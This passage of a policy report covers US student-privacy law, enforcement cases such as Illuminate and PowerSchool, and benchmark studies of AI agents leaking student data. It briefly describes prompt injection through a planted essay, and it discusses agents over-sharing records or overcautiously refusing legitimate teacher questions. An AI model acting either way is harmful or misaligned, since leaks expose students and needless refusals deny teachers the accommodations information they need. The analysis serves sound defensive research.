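| Whom the law binds | Vendors of school products; districts, through contract rules | Districts, the state education department and contractors that receive student data | Vendors of school products, public schools and the State Board |
| Banned uses | Sale, targeted advertising, non-school profiles; AI training from 2027 | Sale and any commercial or marketing use | Sale or rental, targeted advertising, non-school profiles |
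| Improving the product | Allowed, but probably not by AI training from 2027 | Treated as a commercial use | Allowed |
| Main contract terms | Control of records, breach notice, deletion, FERPA compliance | Exclusive purposes, subcontractors, deletion, security plan, parents' bill of rights | Data types, school-official statement, breach costs, deletion, publication |
| Security standard | Reasonable for the type of information | NIST framework and encryption | Reasonable, and at least equal to industry standards |
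| Breach deadline | No fixed number of days in SOPIPA or 49073.1 | Vendor to district, 7 days; district to state, 10; district to families, 60 | Vendor to school, 30 days; school to parents, 30 |
| Parents' rights beyond FERPA | Deletion of some data after the student leaves; from 2027, access to it as well | Findings on a breach complaint, normally within 60 days | Inspection, copies and correction, including data the vendor holds |
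| Penalty | Attorney general's action; from 2027, private suits for $500 or more | Fines and loss of access for up to five years | Attorney general's action under consumer-fraud law |

### One agent under three laws

Suppose a vendor sells the same agent to districts in all three states. The agent reads grades and disability flags and keeps notes from one session to the next. In October, a geometry teacher asks it to help plan a make-up test for a student named Devon. The agent saves the note "Devon, 504 plan, extra time, failing geometry."

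All three states allow the vendor to store the note for the teacher's later use if the paperwork covers it. In Illinois, the agreement must list disability information as a type of data. In New York, the contract must authorize the purpose, and a clause about "answering staff questions" might not cover keeping notes about students from month to month.

The state laws differ more when the vendor wants to use the note for its own work. For example, if the agent keeps forgetting seating accommodations, the vendor's engineers might read a sample of notes to find out why. Illinois and California both permit this because it counts as improving or diagnosing the service. New York's definition seems to forbid it, although the vendor could argue that fixing a fault is part of the service the district pays for.

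The vendor might instead train its next model on notes from every district. On the natural reading, New York law forbids this, and California law will from January. In Illinois, the vendor could cite the act's permission to improve its service. But that permission lifts only the bans in its own section, and another section forbids processing student information in ways incompatible with school purposes. FERPA's limits on use also apply. An Illinois district that wants to rule out training should therefore do so in the contract.

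States also define a breach differently. Suppose the agent shows Devon's note to a football coach who asked about eligibility and had no need to know about the 504 plan. New York's definition includes any disclosure, even an unintended one, to a person not authorized to receive the data, so the district would have to report this one to the state and tell Devon's parents. Illinois counts only an unauthorized acquisition that compromises the data, and excludes an employee's good-faith acquisition for a legitimate school purpose, so the coach's accidental view of the note probably isn't a breach there.

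Under New York's broad definition, families would hear about small mistakes that other states don't require districts to report. The definition could also give a district a reason to make its agent refuse doubtful requests, since the district must report wrong disclosures but not wrong refusals. State vendor laws deal almost entirely with leakage, and the duty to tell Devon's geometry teacher about Devon's accommodations still comes from federal disability law.

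Illinois law is the clearest on whether Devon's mother can see the note. SOPPA lets her inspect identifiable information that a school employee gave the vendor for school purposes, whoever keeps it. Under FERPA, it is unsettled whether a school "maintains" an agent's memory or transcripts. In New York and California, she would mostly have to rely on FERPA while Devon is enrolled.

From January, California will also require the vendor to delete information once it has served the specific purpose the vendor collected it for. The law exempts official records such as grades and IEPs. A note saved to help with one geometry test doesn't seem to be an official record, so the vendor should probably delete it by the end of the course.

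### When the user is under 13

Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the operator of a reading tutor that talks to a nine-year-old needs consent from the child's parents, who can also review the data the operator has collected and have it deleted. COPPA covers a service that isn't aimed at children only if its operator knows a user is under 13, but an operator whose agent reads the child's grade level from the district's database would find it hard to deny knowing this.

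Schools have long consented to the collection of children's information on parents' behalf. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allows this in its guidance only when the company collects the information for the school's educational purposes and not for other commercial ones. A school can therefore authorize the tutor to store the girl's answers so that it can choose her next passage, but the school probably can't authorize the company to train a commercial model on them.

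The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Under the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), personal information now includes biometric identifiers that software can use to recognize someone. The amendments also revised operators' duties on security, retention and deletion, which matter for an AI agent that remembers conversations. While discussing a story with an AI tutor, a child may mention her medication or her parents' arguments, and the operator has to decide how long to keep that information.

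Operators now also need separate consent to disclose children's data to third parties, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule*. The rule makes an exception for disclosures that are integral to the service. This exception seems to cover sending a child's question to a model provider so that the tutor can answer it. In explaining the rule, however, the commission wrote that disclosing children's data to train AI is not integral.

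The FTC had proposed in January 2024 to write school consent into the rule itself. The proposal would also have required schools and vendors to sign contracts giving schools control of the data, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals. The commission dropped these provisions from the final rule, explaining that the Department of Education was planning to amend its FERPA regulations and that the two sets of rules might conflict. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025) notes that the FTC will keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

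In *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*, the student-privacy group PIPC called the FTC's reason for waiting "a flimsy excuse." It argued that the mere possibility of new FERPA rules was no reason to leave schools and parents uncertain. The FTC had a fair point at first, since a district would struggle with two federal definitions of what a school may authorize. But the Education Department's proposal is still outstanding more than a year and a half later, so the delay looks harder to justify. Meanwhile, school consent rests on guidance, which the FTC can change more easily than a rule.

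### New state rules in 2026

New Mexico's debate began with Amira, AI software that listens to children read and screens for dyslexia. The state requires schools to use it. Robbins (2026) reports in *APS keeps AI reading tool as Santa Fe pauses over privacy fears* that Santa Fe's schools paused it over privacy concerns while Albuquerque's kept it. By September, 35 lawmakers had raised concerns about the software, and the company was disputing those concerns (Willis (2026), in *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers*).

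The state's Public Education Department has since proposed a student-data rule that would allow some AI training and would not apply retroactively to existing vendor contracts (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*). The Department also maintains that Amira's recordings aren't biometric voiceprints.

Exempting existing contracts would presumably leave the Amira contract, which prompted much of the concern, outside the new safeguards until someone renews or replaces it. A district that connects an agent shortly before the rule takes effect might also lock in weaker terms for years. The argument for the exemption is that districts and vendors agreed on prices and terms under the old rules. On training, New Mexico would be more permissive than California, where lawmakers considered and rejected an exception for training that benefits schools.

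Florida has instead regulated students' use of AI. In September its Board of Education approved rules under which parents must opt in before public and charter school students interact directly with AI instructional tools (Saunders (2026), in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*). The rules would cover a chatbot tutor but not, on their face, an agent that only a counselor uses, even though that agent may read far more sensitive records.

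Other states have considered rules on what AI may decide. MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks legislation, counted 134 bills on AI in education in 31 states by April. It cites measures in Oklahoma and Maryland that would require human oversight and stop AI from making high-stakes decisions about students. Such a law would bar an agent from placing children in remedial classes but might allow it to draft a recommendation for a teacher. Most bills never pass, and the count doesn't show how many of these became law.

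California's SB 1159, signed in September, addresses AI agents directly, though it isn't specific to schools. It excludes AI systems from the definition of a "person" under the state's public-records and open-meetings laws, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). School districts are subject to both laws, so an agent can't request a district's records in its own right, although a person could still use one to draft a request.

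### The patchwork complaint

Technology companies have long complained that the patchwork of state privacy laws raises costs and makes it hard to offer one product nationwide. The differences between California, New York and Illinois partly support this complaint. A vendor selling one agent in all three states has to track two sets of breach deadlines, several lists of contract terms and conflicting rules on product improvement. A large company can hire lawyers for this more easily than a small start-up can. Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed AB 1159, but *Tech companies are selling kids’ data* (Echelman, 2026) reports that neither responded to a request for comment.

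California's Assembly committee found that the evidence supported more rigorous rules to protect students, and it described people's control over their personal information as a fundamental right. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse points out that the bill places legal duties on companies, not on schools or parents. Vendors may still pass the costs of meeting those duties on to districts.

The states have the stronger argument for now. Many of their laws share California's model, and a vendor can usually satisfy several at once by following the strictest, for instance by reporting every breach within seven days and never training on identifiable records. Some groups want rules that are more uniform but no weaker. ExcelinEd's *Preparing Our Schools* (2026) offers states a model policy and argues that companies should never sell students' information or train a "corporate algorithm" on it. A single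 federal standard would be simpler still, but the FTC has put off its rules on schools, and states that waited for them would have left the gap unfilled.

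## What have enforcement cases punished?

Regulators have brought only a few cases over student data, usually after a company exposed or misused large numbers of children's records. Most of the best-documented cases involve ordinary software, but an AI agent could repeat the same failures and make some of them worse.

### Who can act

A parent who thinks a school has violated FERPA can complain to the Department of Education's Student Privacy Policy Office, normally within 180 days of learning about the problem. If the office finds a violation, it tells the school what to change and gives it a reasonable time to do so. The Department can cut off federal funds to the school only if it still doesn't comply, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

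No school is known to have lost its federal funding for violating FERPA. The money pays for services to disabled and low-income children, so cutting it off would hurt many of the students FERPA is meant to protect. The threat still gives the Department leverage, as in its dispute with California over parents' access to records. The government can also go to court. The Congressional Research Service cites *United States v. Miami University* (2002), in which a federal appeals court upheld an injunction that stopped the university from releasing student records.

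FERPA has one sanction aimed at outside companies. If a vendor improperly passes on a school's records, that school must deny it access to personally identifiable information from education records for at least five years. The vendor pays no fine and can keep its other customers. The sanction would fit a vendor whose agent sends a student's diagnosis to a search company without authority. It fits a data breach less well, because a hacked company didn't choose to pass anything on.

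The FTC can act directly against companies, both by enforcing COPPA and by pursuing any "unfair or deceptive" business practice. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A vendor that promises to encrypt student records and then stores them as plain text has deceived its customers. COPPA violations can bring civil penalties, but the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can impose an order and seek penalties if the company later violates that order.

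Besides student-privacy laws, state attorneys general can use laws on consumer protection, data security and medical confidentiality, many of which let them collect money for a company's first violation.

### Why families can't sue under FERPA

The plaintiff in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) was a student in Washington State who wanted to become a teacher. The state required new teachers to have an affidavit of good character from their college. A university employee overheard a conversation alleging that Doe had committed sexual misconduct, investigated the allegations, and identified him when discussing them with the state's teacher-certification agency. Doe learned of this only when the university told him he wouldn't get the affidavit. A jury awarded him more than $1 million, including $450,000 for the FERPA violation.

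FERPA doesn't expressly allow anyone to sue, so Doe had relied on Section 1983, a civil-rights statute that lets people sue those who violate their federal rights while acting under state authority. The Supreme Court held that FERPA's disclosure rules create no rights enforceable under Section 1983, because they bar the Secretary of Education from funding schools with certain policies or practices rather than granting rights to individual students. The Court also inferred that Congress didn't want judges around the country to interpret the law differently, since it had set up a central office to handle complaints.

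Justice Stevens dissented, pointing out that the statute repeatedly uses the word "rights" and that parents have no guarantee the Department will act on a complaint. That lack of a guarantee still matters, because parents can't get damages under FERPA even when the violation is clear, such as when an agent emails a girl's psychological evaluation to another family.

Students and parents may have a claim under another law. Bloomberg Law's *Chicago Student Advances PowerSchool Suit Over Data Collection* (2025) describes a suit by a student and his parent against PowerSchool and the Chicago Board of Education over a college-planning platform. A federal judge dismissed the Section 1983 claims against PowerSchool but allowed claims for breach of contract and for violations of federal and California electronic communications laws. Lawyers might bring similar claims against a vendor whose AI agent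 records what students type.

### Edmodo: advertising, old accounts and teachers' consent

Edmodo ran online classrooms where teachers could post assignments, give quizzes and message students. The company estimated that about 600,000 American children under 13 used the platform in 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), filed on the FTC's behalf, accused Edmodo of violating COPPA and treating schools unfairly.

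According to the government, Edmodo let advertising partners collect the IP addresses of students on its free version to show them ads. The ads were contextual, meaning they usually depend on the page being viewed and not on a profile of the user. Even so, the government argued that teachers could not have authorized the advertising on parents' behalf, because it wasn't an educational purpose.

Edmodo had also tried to pass its legal duties on to teachers. Teachers could sign up without asking their schools. They had to open the terms of service and scroll to the bottom of the second page to learn that they were "solely responsible" for complying with COPPA and needed written consent from every parent. The terms offered a sample permission slip, but the link was missing. Some schools that did contact parents wrongly told them that Edmodo had no ads.

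Until March 2020, the company kept children's information indefinitely. It had built up about 36 million student accounts, of which only one million were active. It then began deleting accounts after two years of inactivity, but the government alleged that it had never justified keeping them that long.

Edmodo settled, so the allegations never went to trial. A federal court imposed a permanent injunction and a $6 million penalty, but suspended the penalty because the company couldn't pay, according to *Permanent Injunction Imposed On Online Education Platform Company Edmodo, LLC*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. By then Edmodo had closed its American service. The order also required Edmodo to delete any models or algorithms it had built with children's information collected without proper consent, as the FTC explained in its guidance on the case. An AI company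 might fear this more than a fine, because if it trains a tutoring model on children's conversations without valid consent, it could have to delete the model as well as the conversations.

An agent can also send data to companies that don't need it, even if it shows no ads. For example, a reading tutor might pass a child's question and device identifier to an analytics service that doesn't help answer the question. The tutor's vendor could write terms that make teachers responsible for this, but under the government's reading of COPPA, the vendor would still be responsible.

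### Illuminate: old credentials and old data

Illuminate Education sells software that schools use to take attendance, track behavior and screen for learning disabilities. In late December 2021, an intruder tried five stolen sets of access keys on the company's cloud accounts. The fifth set still worked, though it belonged to a former employee with administrator powers who had left more than three years earlier. The FTC's *Complaint* dates the employee's departure to April 2018, while the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dates it to 2017.

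The FTC alleges that the intruder used them to create a new account that could bypass multi-factor authentication, then copied 787 database backups. These held information on more than 10.1 million students, including disabilities, special-education needs, discipline and homelessness. Illuminate noticed the intrusion on January 8, 2022, when several of its websites went down. By then, its monitoring tool had flagged 44 unusual events that nobody had reviewed, according to the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that sets out the state's findings.

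The company paid a ransom but couldn't confirm that the intruder had deleted everything. It was also slow to tell families. Its contracts promised some districts notice within 24 or 48 hours, but the first notices went out between March and July 2022. In October 2023 it identified nearly 387,000 more students whose data the intruder had taken. The FTC attributes part of this delay to the company's lack of a proper data inventory.

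Illuminate should no longer have held some of the stolen data. The breach exposed a former New York customer's records from about 2011 to 2013, and records from an Illinois district that had never started using the product. Illuminate had known since 2021 that it was failing to delete data as its contracts required.

Illuminate had also promised New York districts that it would encrypt student data, close the accounts of departed employees, and keep access keys out of its software code. The state found that the company had broken all three promises. A consultant had warned Illuminate about inactive accounts in January 2020 and again in February 2021.

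| Who acted | Students affected | Payment | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | 10.1 million nationwide | None | Unfair and deceptive practices |
| California | 3 million | $3.25 million | Student-privacy, medical-confidentiality and consumer laws |
| New York | 1.7 million | $1.7 million | Education Law 2-d and consumer laws |
| Connecticut | 28,610 | $150,000 | Student Data Privacy Law |

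The state figures come from the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025). Together the three states collected just over a dollar per student. These were the first actions under California's and Connecticut's student-privacy laws and the second major action under New York's, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025).

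Illuminate neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations or New York's findings, and no court has ruled on them. They are still fairly strong evidence because Illuminate acknowledged in its analysis after the breach that the working credential had belonged to an employee who left in 2018, and because the consultant had put its warnings in writing.

The FTC finalized its order against Illuminate in June 2026. The *Decision and Order* requires Illuminate to limit its employees' access to the information they need for their duties, and to remove that access within 30 days when they no longer need it. Illuminate must also publish a schedule for deleting data, encrypt its databases, and have outsiders assess its security for ten years. It may not collect, process or keep information that it doesn't reasonably need to serve its customers, unless they ask it to. *FTC Finalizes Settlement with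 Illuminate Education* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, reports that the FTC strengthened the limits on data after EPIC and others commented on the draft.

Illuminate's problem with old keys could easily recur with agents. A district might test an agent, decide against buying it, and forget to revoke the connector's key. Because no employee has resigned, nothing would prompt the technology office to close an account. Someone who later stole the key could read whatever the agent could. Illuminate had also written three of the five keys into its software code at some point, although it never found out how the intruder got the keys. A developer who puts a district's token into a connector's settings file creates a similar risk.

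Agents can also make intruders harder to notice. A clerk's account that suddenly reads 9,000 files overnight looks suspicious. But an agent that compiles attendance reports may read that many every night, so a monitoring tool has to distinguish the agent's normal bulk reading from a thief's.

Agents could also make retention problems worse. A district may delete a student's record from its main database while the agent's vendor keeps the same details in transcripts, saved memory and test files. Illuminate had trouble identifying the affected students in databases, and finding every child mentioned in a year of conversations would probably be harder.

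### PowerSchool: support access

The PowerSchool breach exposed data from the student information system, the database that a school's AI agent is most likely to query. In December 2024, an intruder used stolen credentials to enter PowerSource, the company's customer-support portal. The portal lets outside support companies access PowerSchool's systems for maintenance, so one login could expose the records of many districts.

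Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) puts the number of people affected by the PowerSchool breach at nearly 50 million students and teachers in 4,700 districts, while the National Law Review gives 60 million students and 10 million teachers. The stolen data included Social Security numbers, medical information, disability records and custody information. In October 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced Matthew Lane, a college student who had pleaded guilty to the attack, to four years in prison.

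Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025 under its laws on deceptive trade practices and identity theft. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* alleges that the breach affected more than 800,000 Texas students and teachers. PowerSchool had advertised "state-of-the-art" protection, and its contracts with schools promised encryption and controls on remote access. Texas alleges that the company kept students' and teachers' information in two unencrypted databases. The petition also cites a PowerSchool blog post from September 2024, three months before the breach, that advised schools to grant fewer administrator privileges and use multi-factor authentication.

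These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but the legal standard favors Texas. Under its consumer law, a statement can be deceptive if it could mislead even a "credulous" person. North Carolina's attorney general has also been investigating. The breach affected nearly four million students, parents and teachers there, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Demands Accountability from PowerSchool over 2024 Data Breach*.

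Families and districts have also sued, and a federal court in San Diego is handling their cases together. In March 2026, Judge Roger Benitez allowed many of the claims to proceed against PowerSchool and its owner, the investment firm Bain Capital. The families' surviving claims against PowerSchool include negligence and breach of fiduciary duty, according to *In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, a law firm that represents them. A week later, Benitez allowed negligence claims against Movate, a PowerSchool contractor.

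The plaintiffs allege that Bain directed PowerSchool to move cybersecurity work to contractors overseas. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026), they claim this required tools that let contractors bypass consent steps and reach districts' computers. At this stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the rulings don't establish that any of this happened.

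School districts can also pursue PowerSchool for breach of contract, according to *PowerSchool Holdings, Inc*, a page by KTMC, one of the law firms representing the districts. This could matter for districts that buy AI agents, because a district cannot sue a vendor for violating FERPA but may be able to sue it for breaking a data privacy agreement. A specific promise, such as "support staff may open our records only after we approve each session", will probably be easier to enforce than a promise of "industry-standard security."

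Agent vendors need some support access too. When an agent gives a counselor the wrong schedule, an engineer may have to read the conversation and the records the agent retrieved to find out why. If the engineer can open any district's conversations at any time, so can anyone who steals the engineer's login. A vendor might also use an AI agent to answer support tickets. That agent could have broad permissions all day, whereas a technician might need them only for one repair.

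### AllHere: student data in a chatbot's prompts

The closest of these products to a school AI agent was "Ed," a chatbot that the Los Angeles school district launched in March 2024. It could tell students and parents about grades, attendance and assignments. The start-up AllHere built it under a contract worth up to $6 million, of which the district paid about half. In June 2024, AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district took the chatbot offline.

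The main public account of how Ed handled data comes from Chris Whiteley, a former senior director of software engineering at AllHere. In July 2024, Whiteley told The 74, an education news outlet, that the chatbot put students' personal information into its prompts even when the question didn't require it. He said it shared those prompts with outside companies that didn't need them and sent most requests to servers abroad, which broke the district's data rules. The district's inspector general opened an investigation.

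If the account is accurate, a student could have asked a general question, such as how to join the chess club, and the system could have sent her personal details along with it. She wouldn't have known, because the answer didn't need to include them. FERPA doesn't forbid processing records abroad, but a vendor that ignores its district's limits on where data may go is hard to describe as under the district's direct control.

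The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* states as fact that a Los Angeles contractor, which it doesn't name, misused student data. Whiteley's inside knowledge makes his account credible, but it is an allegation, not an official finding. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with fraud and identity theft, accusing her of lying to investors about the company's revenue and customers. Those charges don't concern student data, so a conviction wouldn't settle whether Whiteley was right.

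Whiteley describes a mistake that is easy to make with an agent. A developer can get better answers by attaching a student's whole profile to every prompt, because the model has the details whenever it needs them, but this also sends those details to every company that processes the prompt. The developer could instead retrieve a record only when the question calls for it, which takes more work to build and can make answers slower.

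### Do these cases encourage schools to hide too much?

Privacy regulators pursued Edmodo, Illuminate and PowerSchool over how the companies collected, kept or protected data and what they told customers about it. Failures to tell a teacher about a student's accommodations come up in disability complaints, not in these cases. The Student Privacy Policy Office can act when a school withholds records from parents, as it did in California, but not when a school withholds them from a teacher.

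The attack on Illuminate exposed data and also made some of it unavailable. The intruder deleted parts of the company's databases, and several websites stopped working. In describing the injury to students, the FTC included the risk that exposure of a student's IEP status could hurt her chances of a job or a college place, but it didn't include any harm to students whose teachers couldn't open their information. One might infer that vendors and districts will protect themselves by withholding too much information, and the case gives this some support.

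California's legal theory could also make vendors wary of disability data. The state argued that Illuminate counted as a health-care provider under California's medical-confidentiality law because its software held medical information connected to special education, such as a code for a traumatic brain injury. The state sought up to $2,500 per violation, but the company settled before any court ruled on the theory. A vendor's lawyer who reads the complaint might still suggest leaving disability data out of an agent, which then couldn't tell a teacher whether a student should get extra time.

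However, California also faulted Illuminate for keeping its backups in the same part of its network as its live databases, which let the intruder delete both. The state's student-privacy law requires vendors to protect data from destruction as well as disclosure, so regulators there do care whether schools can still use their records. The FTC's order prohibits Illuminate from misrepresenting the "availability" of information and lets customers ask the company to keep data it would otherwise have to delete.

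The regulators also don't require a vendor to withhold information about students' accommodations from teachers. Illuminate could have disabled a former employee's keys, encrypted its backups and deleted a former customer's records without making any current teacher's work harder. A company that blocks disability information in response to the case has misunderstood it, though cautious companies sometimes overreact this way.

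The pressure to withhold information is probably stronger on vendors than on districts. A district can face a privacy complaint if its agent reveals too much and a disability complaint if it reveals too little. The district has the duty to inform teachers, so a vendor whose agent refuses a legitimate question usually risks only an unhappy customer. The vendor may not risk even that, because a substitute teacher who is refused might assume she wasn't allowed to know. Vendors also choose many of the default settings, and a small district may never change them.

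A settlement of about a dollar per student, nearly four years after the breach, gives a vendor little reason to redesign a product. The PowerSchool lawsuits could be much more expensive and might influence vendors more, but they too are about stolen data and broken promises, not about answering teachers' questions.

The evidence that enforcement leads to overblocking is indirect. The complaints against Edmodo and Illuminate give no example of a vendor or district that withheld accommodations because it feared a privacy regulator. The link is plausible, especially for vendors, but the cases can't show how often overblocking happens or whether enforcement causes it. Ordinary caution, poor data and badly designed permissions could produce the same refusals. A better test would be to compare what a company's product let teachers see before and after an enforcement order, and ask the people who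 changed the settings why.

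## How do AI agents leak personal information, and how often?

Intruders stole data from Illuminate and PowerSchool, but an AI agent can also leak a student's information during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking it and every login is valid. Researchers have measured this mostly in simulated offices and personal accounts, with invented emails, calendars and records. Leak rates range from about a tenth of tasks to nearly all of them, depending on the model and the difficulty of the test.

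### What counts as a leak

Most of these tests rely on contextual integrity, an idea the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient expects to reach a doctor but not a bank's loan officer. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls contextual integrity the de facto standard framework and describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

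The table uses Luis, the tenth-grader with epilepsy and a reading disability, as an example. In each row, the school is the sender and Luis is the subject.

| Recipient | Information | Terms | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School nurse | His epilepsy, medication and doctor's instructions | To treat him if he has a seizure | Yes |
| Chemistry teacher | His IEP, including the rest he needs after a seizure | To carry out the plan | Yes, and IDEA requires it |
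| Swimming coach | That he has seizures, and how to respond | To keep him safe in the water | Yes |
| Swimming coach | His reading disability | None that relate to swimming | No |
| Basketball coach | His epilepsy | The coach asked only whether his grades make him eligible | No |

A rule such as "never reveal a diagnosis" would get the first three rows wrong, and "staff may see diagnoses" would get the last two wrong. The sender also matters, because nobody violates Luis's privacy if he tells the basketball coach about his epilepsy himself.

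FERPA's test of legitimate educational interest is similar, since it depends on who wants the record and why. But norms and law can differ. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) includes a case in which a professor gives a student's grades to the parents because the student is doing badly. Many people might find that reasonable, but FERPA requires the college student's consent or an exception. An agent that follows general norms could therefore break the law.

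### Reaching more than the user should see

Suppose an attendance clerk asks an agent with district-wide access for a guardian's phone number, and the agent retrieves the student's whole record, including the counselor's notes. The clerk may see the notes in the answer or get them by asking a follow-up question.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) measured how often agents fetch more information than a task needs. Its 1,182 cases cover 16 fields, including education, and an agent can complete each one without touching the extra information. In one education case, the user asks for a scholarship report in a Word file, which contains everything the committee needs. A spreadsheet with the same name also lists the student's psychiatric treatment and a dormitory complaint. An agent that opens the spreadsheet has fetched too much, even if it never mentions what it read.

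The ten models fetched more data than they needed in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases. A small Llama model had the lowest rate but completed only 54% of its tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate and completed 86%. Models that completed more tasks generally also fetched unneeded data more often, although GPT-5.1 completed 86% of its tasks and fetched too much in only 21% of cases.

Schools often mark sensitive files "confidential," but the label may not stop an agent from revealing their contents. Five of the ten models were more likely to reveal sensitive text in answer to a follow-up question if the text carried such a warning, and three were less likely. The comparison is between different cases, so the warning may not explain the difference, but it isn't a dependable safeguard.

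### Adding true but needless details

A teacher asks an agent to tell a parent volunteer which six children are in her group for the museum trip. The agent sends the six names and adds that one boy "may be unsettled because of the divorce." The teacher had access to that information, but the volunteer needed only the names.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents running on recent models leak personal information, using 936 office tasks involving email, documents, calendars and other applications. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an update for a manager on job candidates. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra included a note about an applicant's criminal record, which the manager had no legitimate reason to see.

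The agents completed 94% to 99% of the tasks but leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of them. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest. The leak rate also depended on the software running the model. Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw, so two school products built on the same model may leak at different rates.

When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times rather than once, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. A district that tests an agent on one progress report and sees no leak therefore can't assume that the agent won't leak information in later ones.

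These rates are much higher than a district should expect in everyday use, because the researchers designed the tasks to induce leaks. They rewrote ordinary requests so that the user wanted, for example, a self-contained document or exact quotations from the source. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent had leaked personal information.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) did not filter its 125 workplace scenarios in this way, but the nine older models it tested still leaked information in 15.8% to 50.9% of them. DeepSeek-R1, which had the lowest leak rate, also passed on only 53% of the information that recipients needed. Users could cause more leaks without meaning to. GPT-5 leaked more often when the user told it to be thorough, and nearly twice as often when the user listed places to look. A teacher would do both by writing "give the substitute everything she needs,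 and check my email and the counselor's folder."

An agent can also send one recipient details that are appropriate only for another. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) included such cases among 117 everyday requests to a personal assistant. The 15 agents tested leaked information in 67.9% of scenarios on average. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and included all the required information in 81%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included all the required information in 97% but leaked in 98%. GPT-5.4's leak rate was low, at 19%, partly because it refused 42% of the requests.

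Some of the leaks the study counts are debatable. In one run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send a colleague, Nora, the remaining items. Nothing on the list was done, so the agent sent all twelve items, including errands to the vet and the dry cleaner. The study counts this as a serious leak, but the agent arguably did what the user asked. A school would have similar trouble scoring an agent that a teacher told to "send Mrs. Ortiz my notes on the class."

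### Carrying facts through memory

Suppose a counselor's agent has saved a note that Maya has anxiety treatment on Tuesdays. Months later, her track coach asks why she keeps missing Tuesday practice. If staff share access to the agent's memory, the coach may learn about the treatment. Even if only the counselor can use that memory, the agent might mention the treatment in a letter recommending Maya for a summer program.

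*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models stored memories about ten invented people, averaging 147 facts each. The models wrote messages for these people to recipients such as landlords, employers and doctors. One message to a financial aid office mentioned a higher dose of blood-pressure medication. GPT-5 revealed 9.6% of the facts to at least one wrong recipient over 40 tasks, and 25.1% when the researchers ran the tasks five times. Over five runs, the other models revealed between 15% (GPT-4o) and 69% (Qwen-3 32B). None of the models passed on more than 60% of the facts that recipients needed.

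The figures count a fact as leaked if it is revealed even once, so they rise the more an agent is used. They are closer to a student's risk over a whole school year than to the chance that any one message contains a leak. The test is also hard to repeat because the released data lacks many of its labels, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026).

Training may help. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a new training method kept a small Qwen model below 5% on the same test, compared with about 26% without it. That result comes from one small model, and a district can't retrain a vendor's model.

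In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri and Carrington (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who had used AI assistants with memory. They said memory saved them from repeatedly explaining their disabilities, but the assistants also brought up that information in conversations where it didn't belong. These adults were talking about themselves and could try to correct the assistant, while Maya may not know that the counselor's agent has a note about her.

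### Following planted text

A language model reads its instructions and any documents as text in the same context, so it can mistake part of a document for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Suppose a student submits an essay containing instructions for the teacher's AI agent. If the agent can also open the gradebook and send messages, it might follow them and send out other students' grades. An email from outside the school could do the same to an agent that reads the office inbox.

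*GapLeak* (2026) describes how a missing piece of information can start such a leak. An agent that can't find something it needs looks in sources it wasn't supposed to use, and misleading guidance on a website then gets it to disclose what it has gathered. Telling the agent to use as little data as possible reduced these leaks only partly, and the agent completed fewer tasks. Even with this instruction, the agent still had access to the other sources.

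### Passing data to an outside tool

An agent can leak a student's personal information while doing a task well. Suppose a school secretary asks an agent to translate a suspension letter into Vietnamese, and it sends the whole letter to an online translation service. The secretary gets a good translation and sees nothing wrong, but another company now has the student's name and offense. Web searches can expose students in the same way, and so can prompts that include a student's full profile. A former AllHere employee alleged that the Los Angeles chatbot's prompts included such profiles.

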